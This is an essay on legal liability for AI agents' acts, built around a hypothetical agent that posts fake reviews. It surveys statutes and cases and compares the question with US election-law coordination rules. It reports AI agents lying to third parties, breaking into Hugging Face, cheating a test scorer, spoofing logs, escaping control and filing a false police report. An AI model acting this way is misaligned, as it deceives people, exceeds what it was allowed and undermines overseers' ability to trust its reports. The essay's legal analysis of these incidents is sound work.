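Suppose a prosecutor charges the shop owner with fraud because the twenty reviews deceived customers into buying from her instead of the rival. Assume she would be guilty if she had written them herself.

In variant A, she gave the AI agent only a goal and never considered that it might lie. She didn't intend the reviews or suspect them, so she didn't wilfully cause them. The result would be the same if the shop were a company, since no employee had a guilty mind either. The firm that sold her the AI agent could be at greater legal risk if its staff knew that their agents regularly did this.

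Her complaints in variant B give the prosecutor a motive. To convict her, the prosecutor would also need evidence that she expected the AI agent to read the messages and respond dishonestly. It would help if the agent had already acted on another private grudge, or if she had told her sister that it would "take care of" the rival. Without such evidence, she is in much the same position as in variant A.

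If she suspected what the AI agent was going to do and told it not to tell her the details, the prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. That would establish knowledge but not necessarily an intent to defraud. A jury could still infer the intent from her decision to let the agent continue while she profited.

In variant C, the owner knew about the reviews by the time she praised them. But a crime generally requires the guilty state of mind at the time of the act, and criminal law has no general equivalent of ratification. Krook cites a 1997 English case under which a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has encouraged the murder. If the AI agent had proposed the reviews and the owner had replied in the same way, a prosecutor could argue that she wilfully caused them. If she had given that reply only after the agent had posted the first twenty, it would not make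 her guilty of those.

It could make her guilty of the twenty-first if she left the AI agent running with the same goal, because she would know how the agent worked and would have told it that she approved. She would also be in trouble if the marketplace asked about the reviews and she replied that they were genuine, because the lie would be her own.

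## What statutes, regulators and courts have said about AI agents

If the rival sued in California, the shop owner might answer that the AI agent posted the reviews by itself. State law has barred that defence since January 1, 2026. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, introduced as AB 316, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The owner used the AI agent, so the section applies to her as well as to the firm that sold it and the company that built the model.

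The definition of AI in Public.Law's reprint of *Civil Code section 1714.46* includes systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so it covers an AI agent that guesses what its owner would like. But the definition only identifies the systems the law applies to, and doesn't make the owner responsible for the guess.

### What AB 316 leaves to prove

Removing a defence doesn't give the rival a claim. A California Legislature analysis starts from the state's existing rule that people are responsible for harm they cause wilfully or through a lack of ordinary care. If the rival sues for negligence, it still has to show that the owner set up or supervised the AI agent carelessly, and that it lost sales as a result. It also has to overcome courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely economic losses in negligence cases.

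The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The owner cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but she can argue that nobody running a small shop would have expected it to do this. The same facts could support both arguments, so courts will have to decide how to tell them apart. She could also point out that the assistant firm had told its agents to raise rankings by "whatever it takes".

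The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". It also says that the people and organisations behind an AI system will be expected to answer in its place. That goes further than the wording of the statute, which doesn't say that an AI agent's act is its user's act. If the owner took every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim against her should still fail in California, as it would have in 2025.

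### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, is one of the US statutes that let software make binding contracts. It calls such software an "electronic agent". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, and the official comment explains that her acts include those of her electronic agent, which it describes as a tool.

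In their comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the drafters assumed that a program works within preset limits, but they anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable.

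Under these rules, the marketplace could argue that the owner agreed to its terms twenty times under made-up names and broke them each time. The AI agent had to open accounts to post the reviews, and the marketplace presumably made each new account holder accept the terms. The owner's wishes would matter little to this argument, because it depends on whose program accepted the terms.

The rival can't use the same rules, because the 1999 law applies to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal with each other electronically, and the rival never made a deal with the owner. The AI agent's clicks can therefore count as the owner's under contract law without making her liable to the rival for the harm the reviews did.

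### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although a court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In deciding whether a product was defective, the court must consider any ability the product had to keep learning after its release. A developer therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that the AI agent learned the behaviour after release.

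A product is defective under the directive if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The developer therefore answers for its product's failings, whatever the user wanted. The directive doesn't attribute the AI agent's acts to the user, who isn't normally among the parties it makes liable.

The directive also leaves out the kind of loss the rival suffered. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data, but excludes purely economic loss, property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. A European in the position of Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post, could not claim under the directive for damage to his reputation, but could claim if the post had caused him harm it covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

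The European Commission proposed a second directive to help victims bring claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims like the rival's therefore depend mainly on each member state's law.

### Companies that blamed their software

Air Canada had already tried a defence like the one AB316 bars, and lost, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. A page on the site that the chatbot had linked to said the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay.

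Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

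The ruling attributes the chatbot's words to the airline, even though the other page gave the correct policy. This suggests that a written policy against false reviews may not protect the owner in variant E. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts differ. The customer had asked the airline a question on its own site, whereas the twenty reviews appeared on someone else's site under invented names, so their readers didn't know they came from the owner.

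In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the alleged "agent" is the software company rather than its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination. US employment laws count an employer's agents as employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday was an agent of those companies because they had delegated rejecting applicants to it. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

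In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

The agent in Judge Lin's theory is Workday the company, not its software, so the theory avoids the question of whether a program can be an agent. It also makes the vendor liable alongside the employers who hired it. Mobley didn't have to prove that anybody wanted to reject older applicants, because his main claim concerned the software's effects. The theory is therefore more useful against the assistant firm than against the shop owner, and only where a statute extends liability to agents, as the employment laws do. The FTC's rule on fake reviews, by contrast, doesn't mention agents in its definition of a business.

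### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

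METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they had found a way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI presumably wanted an accurate measure of what its models could do, which cheating would spoil. The agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, but in a way that served no evident wish of the company, so the incident is closer to variant A than to variant B.

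The investigation also shows that an AI agent's records can be unreliable evidence of why it acted. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so a court in a similar case couldn't assume the logs were authentic.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in on September 29. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

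The suit tests how far AB 316 reaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke a California computer-crime law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes somebody else's system to be accessed. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible".

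AB 316 doesn't justify the word "thus". Stopping OpenAI from blaming its agents doesn't show that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the access. The complaint alleges that some agents recognised that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical", but AB 316 doesn't treat an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge. LASST would do better to rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. It alleges that they took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

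LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. A court could reject this as an injury without deciding who answers for AI agents. Hugging Face would be a more obvious plaintiff, but LASST's founder said Hugging Face wasn't taking action.

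### Foreseeability in place of an order

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

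California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It wants a court to stop the practices, restore money that people lost because of them and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but if every lab knew of the problem, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

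In this complaint, foreseeability replaces instruction, since California describes a company that lost control of its agents, not one that told them to attack. The state says the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks", and that OpenAI knew this when it assigned the tasks. On this theory, a company's wishes hardly matter either, and it can be liable for an attack it wanted to prevent if it had good reason to expect one and didn't take adequate precautions.

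But foreseeability doesn't make the attack OpenAI's own act. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the agents and the company were the same, but the wrongs it alleges are human ones: running unsafe tests, failing to monitor them and misleading the public about both. If OpenAI had tested the same models with excellent safeguards and told the truth about the risks, these allegations would have little basis, even if the agents had still broken in. Vicarious liability could still apply, because it doesn't depend on how careful the employer was.

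The theory is also much harder to use against a shop owner. OpenAI built the models, chose the safeguards and had records of earlier failures. The owner bought a marketing product and may never have heard of an AI agent breaking the law. Her position would be closer to OpenAI's if her AI agent had already posted a false review and she had left it running without changing anything.

In November, four advocacy groups made similar arguments in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has its own AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. In one, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Like the twenty reviews, this was a lie told to a third party, but the complaint's short description doesn't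 suggest that the agent was trying to please anyone.

The complaint also quotes an OpenAI guide that describes AI agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Companies sell AI agents as both independent and working for the customer. A plaintiff could cite the agent's independence to argue that the developer should have expected surprises, and its work for the customer to argue that the customer should answer for them.

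### What federal regulators have left open

The FTC could pursue the shop owner under its rule on fake reviews. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud committed with AI. But he also said the agency shouldn't be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

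The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the result a "dual approach". The FTC still takes action against companies that lie about what their AI products can do, but it has cut back on enforcement over what the products do. If the assistant firm advertised that its AI agents never posted fake reviews, the FTC could sue it for that claim without deciding whose reviews they were. If the firm promised only higher rankings and delivered them, the FTC would have less reason to pursue it under this approach.

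In September, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny, but an investigation doesn't settle whose reviews they are.

Congress hasn't settled this question either. According to Forkast, a trade publication, a July report by the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically about AI agents. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June, would create a registration system and put the FTC in charge of AI agents that serve consumers. Registration could help the rival find out whose agent posted the reviews, but that alone wouldn't make the owner liable.

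The rival can't sue under the FTC's rule, because only the government enforces it. It might instead use the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising about their products without proving that the advertiser meant to deceive. This could solve the problem of economic loss, since such claims cover lost sales. A court would still have to find that the owner, and not just her software, made the false statements.

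### Which versions of the review case the law decides

In variant A, where the AI agent had only a goal, AB 316 stops the owner from blaming the agent's autonomy but doesn't establish that she was careless. The rival would have to show that an ordinary shopkeeper should have expected false reviews. It would have a better chance of showing that the assistant firm should have expected them, particularly if the firm had received complaints about its agents before. No existing rule settles the outcome, which depends on the evidence about the owner and the firm.

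The law is just as unsettled on Variant B. None of these statutes or rulings treats a complaint in a private message as an instruction to an AI agent that can read it. The rival might use the owner's messages to argue that the harm was foreseeable, because it is risky to let an agent with a sales target read about a grudge. But the owner could reply that people give AI agents access to their mailboxes every day, and few expect the agents to act against anyone mentioned in a complaint.

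In a negligence case, the written policy in variant E is evidence that the owner took care, especially if she had checked that the AI agent was following it. But if a court followed *Moffatt* and treated the agent's words as her own, a correct policy that the agent ignored might not protect her, just as a correct web page did not protect Air Canada.

Current law comes closest to a clear answer in variant C, at least for reviews posted after the owner finds out. If she leaves the AI agent running, she can hardly argue that the next false review was unforeseeable, and the FTC could seek penalties based on what she knew. Her liability for the first twenty is less certain, because ratification assumes that someone acted as her agent, and a court might not accept that software can.

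Variant D is the least settled. If the owner's own AI agent read her public post and acted on it, her position would be much the same as in variant B. If a stranger's agent did, AB 316 would apply to the stranger, who used the AI, but not to her. Product liability law would apply to the agent's maker, and contract law to whoever's program had accepted the marketplace's terms. So if she published exactly what she wanted and waited for other people's agents to find it, she would have no connection to the reviews under any of these laws.

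## The election-law test for coordinated spending

A shop owner who publishes what she wants and leaves strangers to do it is in a similar position to a candidate for the US Congress who hopes a rich supporter will pay for advertisements attacking her opponent. If he does, election law treats the advertisements as either his own speech or a contribution to her campaign, depending largely on how he found out what she wanted.

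### Capped gifts and unlimited spending

The question arises because US law caps gifts to candidates but lets people spend as much as they like on their own political advertising. The supporter may give the candidate's campaign only $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general elections, but he may spend $1 million on television ads praising her. If he could let her write the ads and still call them his own, the cap would hardly restrict him.

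In 1974, Congress capped gifts to a candidate at $1,000 per election to stop politicians from selling decisions. Justice Elena Kagan recalls one of the scandals behind the cap in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026). President Nixon told his aides to have dairy producers reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced an increase in milk subsidies. Lawyers call such an exchange of money for official favours quid pro quo corruption.

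In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on independent spending as a restriction on free speech. It considered independent spending less dangerous for two reasons. An advertisement that the candidate had no part in may do her little good, or even harm her. And a supporter who hasn't arranged the spending with her is less likely to be buying a favour. Neither reason applies to spending that they plan together, so the Court let Congress treat it as "disguised contributions" and cap it.

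In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court extended the protection of independent spending to corporations and declared that such spending does not lead to corruption. The same year, a federal appeals court let groups that only spend independently, now known as super PACs, accept donations of any size. *Coordination Reconsidered* (Briffault, 2013) explains that if a super PAC coordinated with its candidate, its donors would face a $5,000 limit and it could not take money from corporations or unions. In the 2012 election, Sheldon and Miriam Adelson gave $30 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney, when an individual could give his campaign only $2,500 per election.

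### The statute and the regulation

Congress wrote the basic rule broadly. Under section 30116(a)(7)(B) of govinfo's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, spending counts as a contribution to a candidate if anyone makes it in "cooperation, consultation, or concert" with the candidate, her committees or their agents, or if one of them requested or suggested it. The general definition in the federal regulations, eCFR's *What does “coordinated” mean?*, also covers agents. If it didn't, a candidate could avoid the rule by communicating with spenders only through her campaign manager.

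Courts, regulators and Congress have disagreed about how much contact these words require. In 1999, a federal court in Washington decided a case about the Christian Coalition, a religious group that had supported many Republican candidates. According to Briffault, the court required "some to-and-fro" between group and campaign. Spending counted as coordinated if the candidate had asked for it, or if the two had discussed it so thoroughly that they became "partners or joint venturers". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, modelled its regulation on the decision.

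Congress was dissatisfied with the result, so in 2002 it repealed the regulation and ordered the FEC to write another, which became section 109.21 (*Coordinated and Independent Expenditures*, Federal Register, 2003). Congress specified that the new regulation must not require "agreement or formal collaboration". The Supreme Court upheld that instruction in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), rejecting arguments that it was too vague and too broad. The Court noted that spending after a "wink or nod" is often as useful to a candidate as cash.

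The current test, in eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, has three parts, and an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all of them:

- **Payment.** Somebody other than the candidate or party pays for at least part of it.
- **Content.** It is of a listed kind. For example, it urges people to vote for or against a candidate, republishes her campaign's own material, or names a House or Senate candidate where she is running within 90 days of her election.
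- **Conduct.** The spender and the campaign have dealt with each other, directly or through somebody else, in one of five ways.

The content requirement can keep an advertisement from counting as coordinated even when it is plainly a joint effort. In 2011, a super PAC called American Crossroads asked the FEC about advertisements that members of Congress would appear in and help to script. The advertisements would run well before the election, wouldn't ask for anybody's vote and didn't fit any other kind of content the requirement lists. Briffault reports that three of the six commissioners would not call them coordinated, so the FEC could not give an answer.

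### Five kinds of conduct

Most of the argument is about conduct, and the easiest kind to recognise is a request or suggestion. If the candidate tells her supporter over dinner that she wishes somebody would run radio advertisements about her opponent's record on hospitals, and he pays for some, her remark counts even though she gave no order and supplied no script. The rule also applies if he proposes the advertisements and she assents, for example by saying "That would be a great help." The regulation doesn't define assent, so lawyers could argue about whether a smile or a quick change of subject qualifies.

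The candidate can also become materially involved in the supporter's decisions about an advertisement, such as its content, audience, timing, length or the station that carries it. Suppose the supporter decides to advertise without a request from the campaign. The candidate's media director then helps shape the advertisement by favoring the second of two drafts and recommending that it run in the final week before the election.

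A substantial discussion between a campaign and a supporter who is paying for an advertisement can count as coordination, even if the campaign leaves every decision to him. The discussion must be about the advertisement, and he must learn something material to it about the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs. Suppose he mentions the advertisement to the campaign manager, who replies that the campaign can't afford television for the last ten days. If he then books those ten days, he has coordinated. He can safely ask where the candidate stands on farm subsidies, because the regulation protects answers about policy as long as they don't include campaign plans.

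Information can also reach the supporter through a common vendor, a business that works for both him and the candidate. Suppose a consulting firm conducts a poll for the candidate and finds that older voters in two towns are wavering. Two months later, the supporter hires the firm to produce his advertisements, and it uses her poll to aim them at those voters. The advertisements are coordinated because the firm had worked for her within the previous 120 days and used what it had learned. Hiring the same firm would not be enough by itself.

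The rule for former employees and contractors is similar. If the candidate's strategist leaves on July 1, joins the supporter's company in August and tells him which districts the campaign is worried about, his advertisements in those districts are coordinated. But the rule stops applying to her when the 120 days run out at the end of October, even if she still remembers everything she learned. In an election year, that is just before the vote, when her knowledge may be most useful.

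In these last two situations, the candidate may know nothing about what happened, so the regulation separates her responsibility from the supporter's. He has made a contribution to her, but she has not accepted one and doesn't have to report it unless she was also involved in one of the first three ways. Her former strategist's involvement can therefore cause the supporter to breach the cap even when she hasn't.

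### Agreements, public information and firewalls

The FEC doesn't have to prove that the candidate and supporter had an agreement for any of the five kinds of conduct. The regulation defines an agreement as a mutual understanding about any material aspect of the advertisement. In the television example, the advertisement is coordinated even if the campaign manager was complaining about money with no idea that the supporter would act on the complaint.

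Four of the five kinds (the campaign's involvement, a discussion, a shared vendor and a former employee) are subject to an exception for public information. They don't make an advertisement coordinated if the supporter got the material information from a publicly available source. *The Coordination Fallacy* (Gilbert and Barnes, 2015) gives the example of a newspaper advertisement containing a photograph that the candidate's staff took. The advertisement is still independent if the photograph was publicly available and the supporter had no other contact with the campaign. Campaigns rely on this exception when they publish their wishes in wording meant for allied groups, a practice known as redboxing. The exception doesn't apply to requests and suggestions, so a supporter who acts on one can't excuse himself by showing that the details were also public.

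A vendor, a former employee or a political committee can also protect itself with a firewall. A media agency could put one team on the candidate's account and another on the supporter's, and prohibit them from sharing information. It must describe the arrangement in a written policy, give the policy to the staff, consultants and clients it affects, and follow it. The protection is lost if specific information shows that material details of the campaign's plans passed through the firewall.

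Election law's treatment of firewalls gives a written policy more weight than it had in *Limpus*, the 1862 case in which a bus company had to pay for a crash even though it had given its drivers a card forbidding them to obstruct competitors. A firewall is meant to keep people from learning what the candidate needs, whereas the bus driver knew what would help his employer and had only an instruction to hold him back.

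Under all these rules, the supporter's advertisement is independent unless the candidate or her campaign asked for it, assented to it or took part in it, or private information about the campaign reached the supporter. This holds even if he shares her aims, knows that she will be delighted and wins her the election. An advertisement that she requested is coordinated even if it costs her votes. Her evident wish therefore counts for little by itself, because the test is whether she or somebody connected with her campaign helped him act on it.

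### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

Political parties used to have their own limits on coordinated spending. In 2026, a national party committee's limit ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and reached about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate in the largest state. On June 30, the Supreme Court struck these limits down 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC*. Two Republican party committees and two Republican politicians had sued in 2022, including JD Vance, who was then running for the Senate.

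The Court had upheld the same limits in 2001. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the appeals court in this case thought it had to follow that decision until the Supreme Court overruled it. The federal government agreed with the plaintiffs, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the limits alongside the Democratic committees.

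Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that the government may stop donors from evading the cap on gifts to candidates, but he thought three other rules did this well enough. The first is the cap itself. The second, the earmarking rule, treats money that a donor gives to a party with directions to use it for a particular candidate as a gift to that candidate. The third requires parties and candidates to disclose what they receive and spend. He also pointed out that most states let parties coordinate freely with their candidates, and that no evidence of resulting corruption had emerged there.

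Defenders of the limits argued that the earmarking rule misses a donor who expects the party to spend his money on a particular candidate but never says so. Kavanaugh replied that "a mere expectation or hope" is not evasion, even if the party is likely to do what the donor hopes, because the donor has no control over the money once he has given it. The Court was deciding whether Congress could restrict the party's speech, not whether the donor should answer for the party's choice. Still, it refused to treat a wish as an instruction just because the recipient would probably fulfil it.

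Kagan's dissent shows how much a donor can achieve without giving an instruction. She imagines a presidential candidate, John Smith, who sets up a joint fundraising committee with his national party and all 50 state parties. A donor can write the committee one cheque for $551,300: $7,000 for Smith's campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties can then pass their shares to the national party, as they often do within a day or two. Without a limit on coordinated spending, the national party can use the money to pay for Smith's advertisements, rent and catering. Smith could promise a favour in return for the cheque, and the donor would never have to say where the money should go.

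Kagan's example was close to real practice. In the case before the Court, a campaign had made an advertisement by itself and sent the bill to the party, which answered, "Received. Will process". Kavanaugh replied that the Court had rejected a similar argument about joint fundraising in 2014, and that any agreement to direct the money would break the earmarking rule. But the donor in Kagan's example doesn't need such an agreement, so Kagan has the better argument on this point. The majority's best answer is the evidence from the states, though that evidence is limited because people who strike corrupt bargains try to hide them.

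The decision leaves the limits on coordination by super PACs in place. The Court said in a footnote that it was not addressing the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups, and Kavanaugh thought parties had an especially strong interest in working with their own candidates. So the supporter's advertisements are still subject to the test in section 109.21. Kagan warned that anybody following the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware" of what could happen to that rule next.

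Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) write in *NRSC v. FEC* that national parties may now appeal more to donors. The law firm Wiley, which filed a brief for the winning side, notes in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits* that the federal disclosure rules remain and that whether similar state limits survive will depend on each state's law.

### The ally who already knows

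Gilbert and Barnes object that the test misses the people best placed to help a candidate. In their example, a politician's friend left her staff 121 days ago and now runs a super PAC that supports her, funded by an oil magnate. Neither the friend nor the magnate consults the politician. But the friend knows her strategy, so the super PAC's advertisements help her as much as if she had planned them, and she may be just as grateful to the magnate when she votes on oil regulations.

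In their formula, an advertisement's value to the candidate is the amount spent multiplied by an "Efficiency Factor", which is 1 for spending she directs and can fall below zero for an advertisement that harms her. The table shows what a supporter would have to spend to give her $50,000 worth of help.

| What the supporter knows | Efficiency factor | Spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| He works directly with the campaign | 1 | $50,000 |
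| He knows its needs well from public sources | 0.9 | about $56,000 |
| He has a rough idea of its needs | 0.5 | $100,000 |
| He knows little about it | 0.1 | $500,000 |

Stricter coordination rules could lower the efficiency factor by keeping the supporter further from the campaign. But after *Citizens United*, Congress can't limit how much he spends independently, so he can make up the difference by spending more. Gilbert and Barnes conclude that the rules mainly restrain people who can't afford to do this, and who are probably less dangerous than those who can.

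The coordination rules do little to prevent corrupt bargains. A donor and a politician could agree that he will provide $100,000 in "value" in return for her vote, without mentioning advertisements, and he could then donate to a super PAC that knows nothing about the deal. That is bribery, but Gilbert and Barnes argue that it wouldn't break the rules. They tentatively conclude that the rules may be unconstitutional because they restrict speech without preventing much corruption.

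The formula uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, and it assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, which seems unlikely once voters have seen the same advertisement many times. Making corruption more expensive is also useful in itself. Gilbert and Barnes acknowledge that if the factor were 0.2, a supporter would need to spend $5 million to provide $1 million in value, and some would decide that the favour wasn't worth it. The test can't detect an ally who already knows what the candidate wants, because no message has to pass between them. Gilbert and Barnes's argument is stronger as an account of this limit than as a reason to abolish the test.

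### Judging the relationship instead

Briffault agrees that the test misses such allies but would repair it. He quotes a former FEC commissioner, who was borrowing a line from the novelist Gore Vidal: "People who think alike don't need to conspire." In the 2012 election, 75 super PACs each supported only one candidate. Together they spent more than $288 million, about 45% of all super PAC spending, and the candidates' former aides ran many of them. Briffault argues that requiring proof of a conversation makes little sense when both sides already share an understanding of the campaign.

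He would instead treat everything a group spends on elections as coordinated if the group concentrates on one candidate or a handful and has close ties to a candidate it supports. Such ties would exist, for example, if the candidate has endorsed the group or helped it raise money, or if the group's staff worked for her or her party in the current or previous election cycle. The FEC would not have to prove that anybody discussed an advertisement or passed on a secret.

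Briffault's proposal would replace a test based mainly on communication with one based on a relationship, like the test for vicarious liability. But the relationship is looser than employment, because a candidate may have no control over a former aide who sets up a super PAC without asking her, whereas an employer can tell a clerk to stop. The proposal would restrict the aide's spending because he used to work for the candidate.

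Gilbert and Barnes doubt that it would work for long. If the law required a group to support ten candidates, it could spend $1,000 on each of nine and $91,000 on the tenth. Briffault had already suggested preventing this by covering any group that spends more than half its election money on one candidate. Gilbert and Barnes's other objection is harder to answer. A group could replace the former aides with strangers who study the candidate's speeches and website, and its advertisements might be nearly as useful to her.

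According to Gilbert and Barnes, the election-law scholar Richard Hasen raises a different objection, that Briffault confuses coordination with common purpose. This is the main free-speech argument for a narrow test. A religious group may back a candidate because she agrees with it, repeat her arguments and attack her opponent in the same week that she does, which can look exactly like coordination from the outside. The judge in the Christian Coalition case held that "singing from the same page" as a campaign did not prove coordination, and that courts can't infer it merely from a group's inside knowledge of the campaign. The judge also wanted groups to be able to question candidates about policy before deciding whom to support.

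If shared aims and a useful result were enough to prove coordination, the cap would apply to almost every effective supporter. Briffault accepts part of this argument. He would still require evidence of contact for groups that existed before the campaign and have their own goals, and his proposal would not apply to super PACs that support many candidates.

The case for a narrow test rests on the value of political speech. In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court repeated that when the line between corruption and ordinary influence is unclear, courts should err on the side of protecting that speech. Someone who publishes lies about a competitor's goods has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

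## How campaigns get round the test, and how rarely it is enforced

A narrow test protects speech, but it also shows campaigns what to avoid. A candidate who can't phone a super PAC can still publish her wishes, make her plans before she officially becomes a candidate, or rely on people who already know what she needs. Much of the evidence on these tactics comes from the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules and has filed many of the complaints. According to its paper *The Illusion of Independence* (2023), outside groups spent an estimated $9.33 billion on elections in the 13 years after *Citizens United*, and the FEC did not penalise anyone for a coordinated communication.

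### Requests in public

In 2022, the campaign website of Julia Brownley, a Democratic congresswoman from California, included a sentence telling allied groups how to advertise against her opponent, Matt Jacobs. This practice is called redboxing because campaigns used to put such messages inside a red box.

| Words on Brownley's page | What an allied advertiser would understand |
|---|---|
| "Women voters", especially independents, younger Latinas and liberal Republicans who support abortion rights | The audience to target |
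| "need to see" | Make a video, since "need to read" would mean letters |
| "on OTT and digital" | Buy space on streaming television ("over-the-top" services) and online |
| "a vote for Matt Jacobs could make abortion illegal here in California" | The message |

Three days after the request appeared, a super PAC called Center Forward Committee paid for an advertisement with the line, "With Matt Jacobs, abortion could be illegal right here." Brownley's situation resembled that of the shop owner in variant D, who posts her wish where strangers' AI agents will read it.

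The similar wording doesn't prove that the super PAC copied the page, because the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* that June and a Democratic group had reason to advertise about abortion without a hint. The timing is stronger evidence, but under the federal rules the super PAC could probably have admitted using the page without penalty.

This gap comes from the FEC's 2003 explanation of the rule, since the regulation's exception for public information doesn't cover requests. Bailey recounts in *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley* (2026) that the agency said a request counts only if it goes to a select audience, such as an email to ten allies rather than a web page anyone can open.

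In 2022, the commissioners applied the same reasoning when they dismissed a complaint against a campaign that had used Twitter to post instructions for a super PAC's advertisements. Three Republicans and a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, signed the statement explaining why, so the decision was not partisan.

The FEC's reading depends on who can see a request, even if the campaign has done its best to hide it. In 2026, the website of Scott Singer, a Republican candidate in Florida, linked to a memo about how voters "need to receive" good news about him. The link was inside a thin line at the bottom of the page, according to *Democrats Embrace 'Redboxing' Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*, an August 2026 review by the Washington news site NOTUS.

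A political consultant told Sharma, for *Voters Need to Know* (2021), that super PACs had complained about having to check many candidates' websites for these pages every day. The parties responded by building sites that collected the requests in one place. Sharma lists five signals of a redbox: a coloured box, a phrase such as "voters need to know", a party site of this kind, details of whom to target, and supporting documents or footage.

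One of Sharma's examples comes from Montana's 2018 Senate race. On October 11, Senator Jon Tester's campaign updated its redbox to suggest attacking his opponent's record on veterans' benefits. Five days later, two super PACs bought $850,000 of airtime, and their advertisement showed a Vietnam veteran criticising the opponent's votes on veterans.

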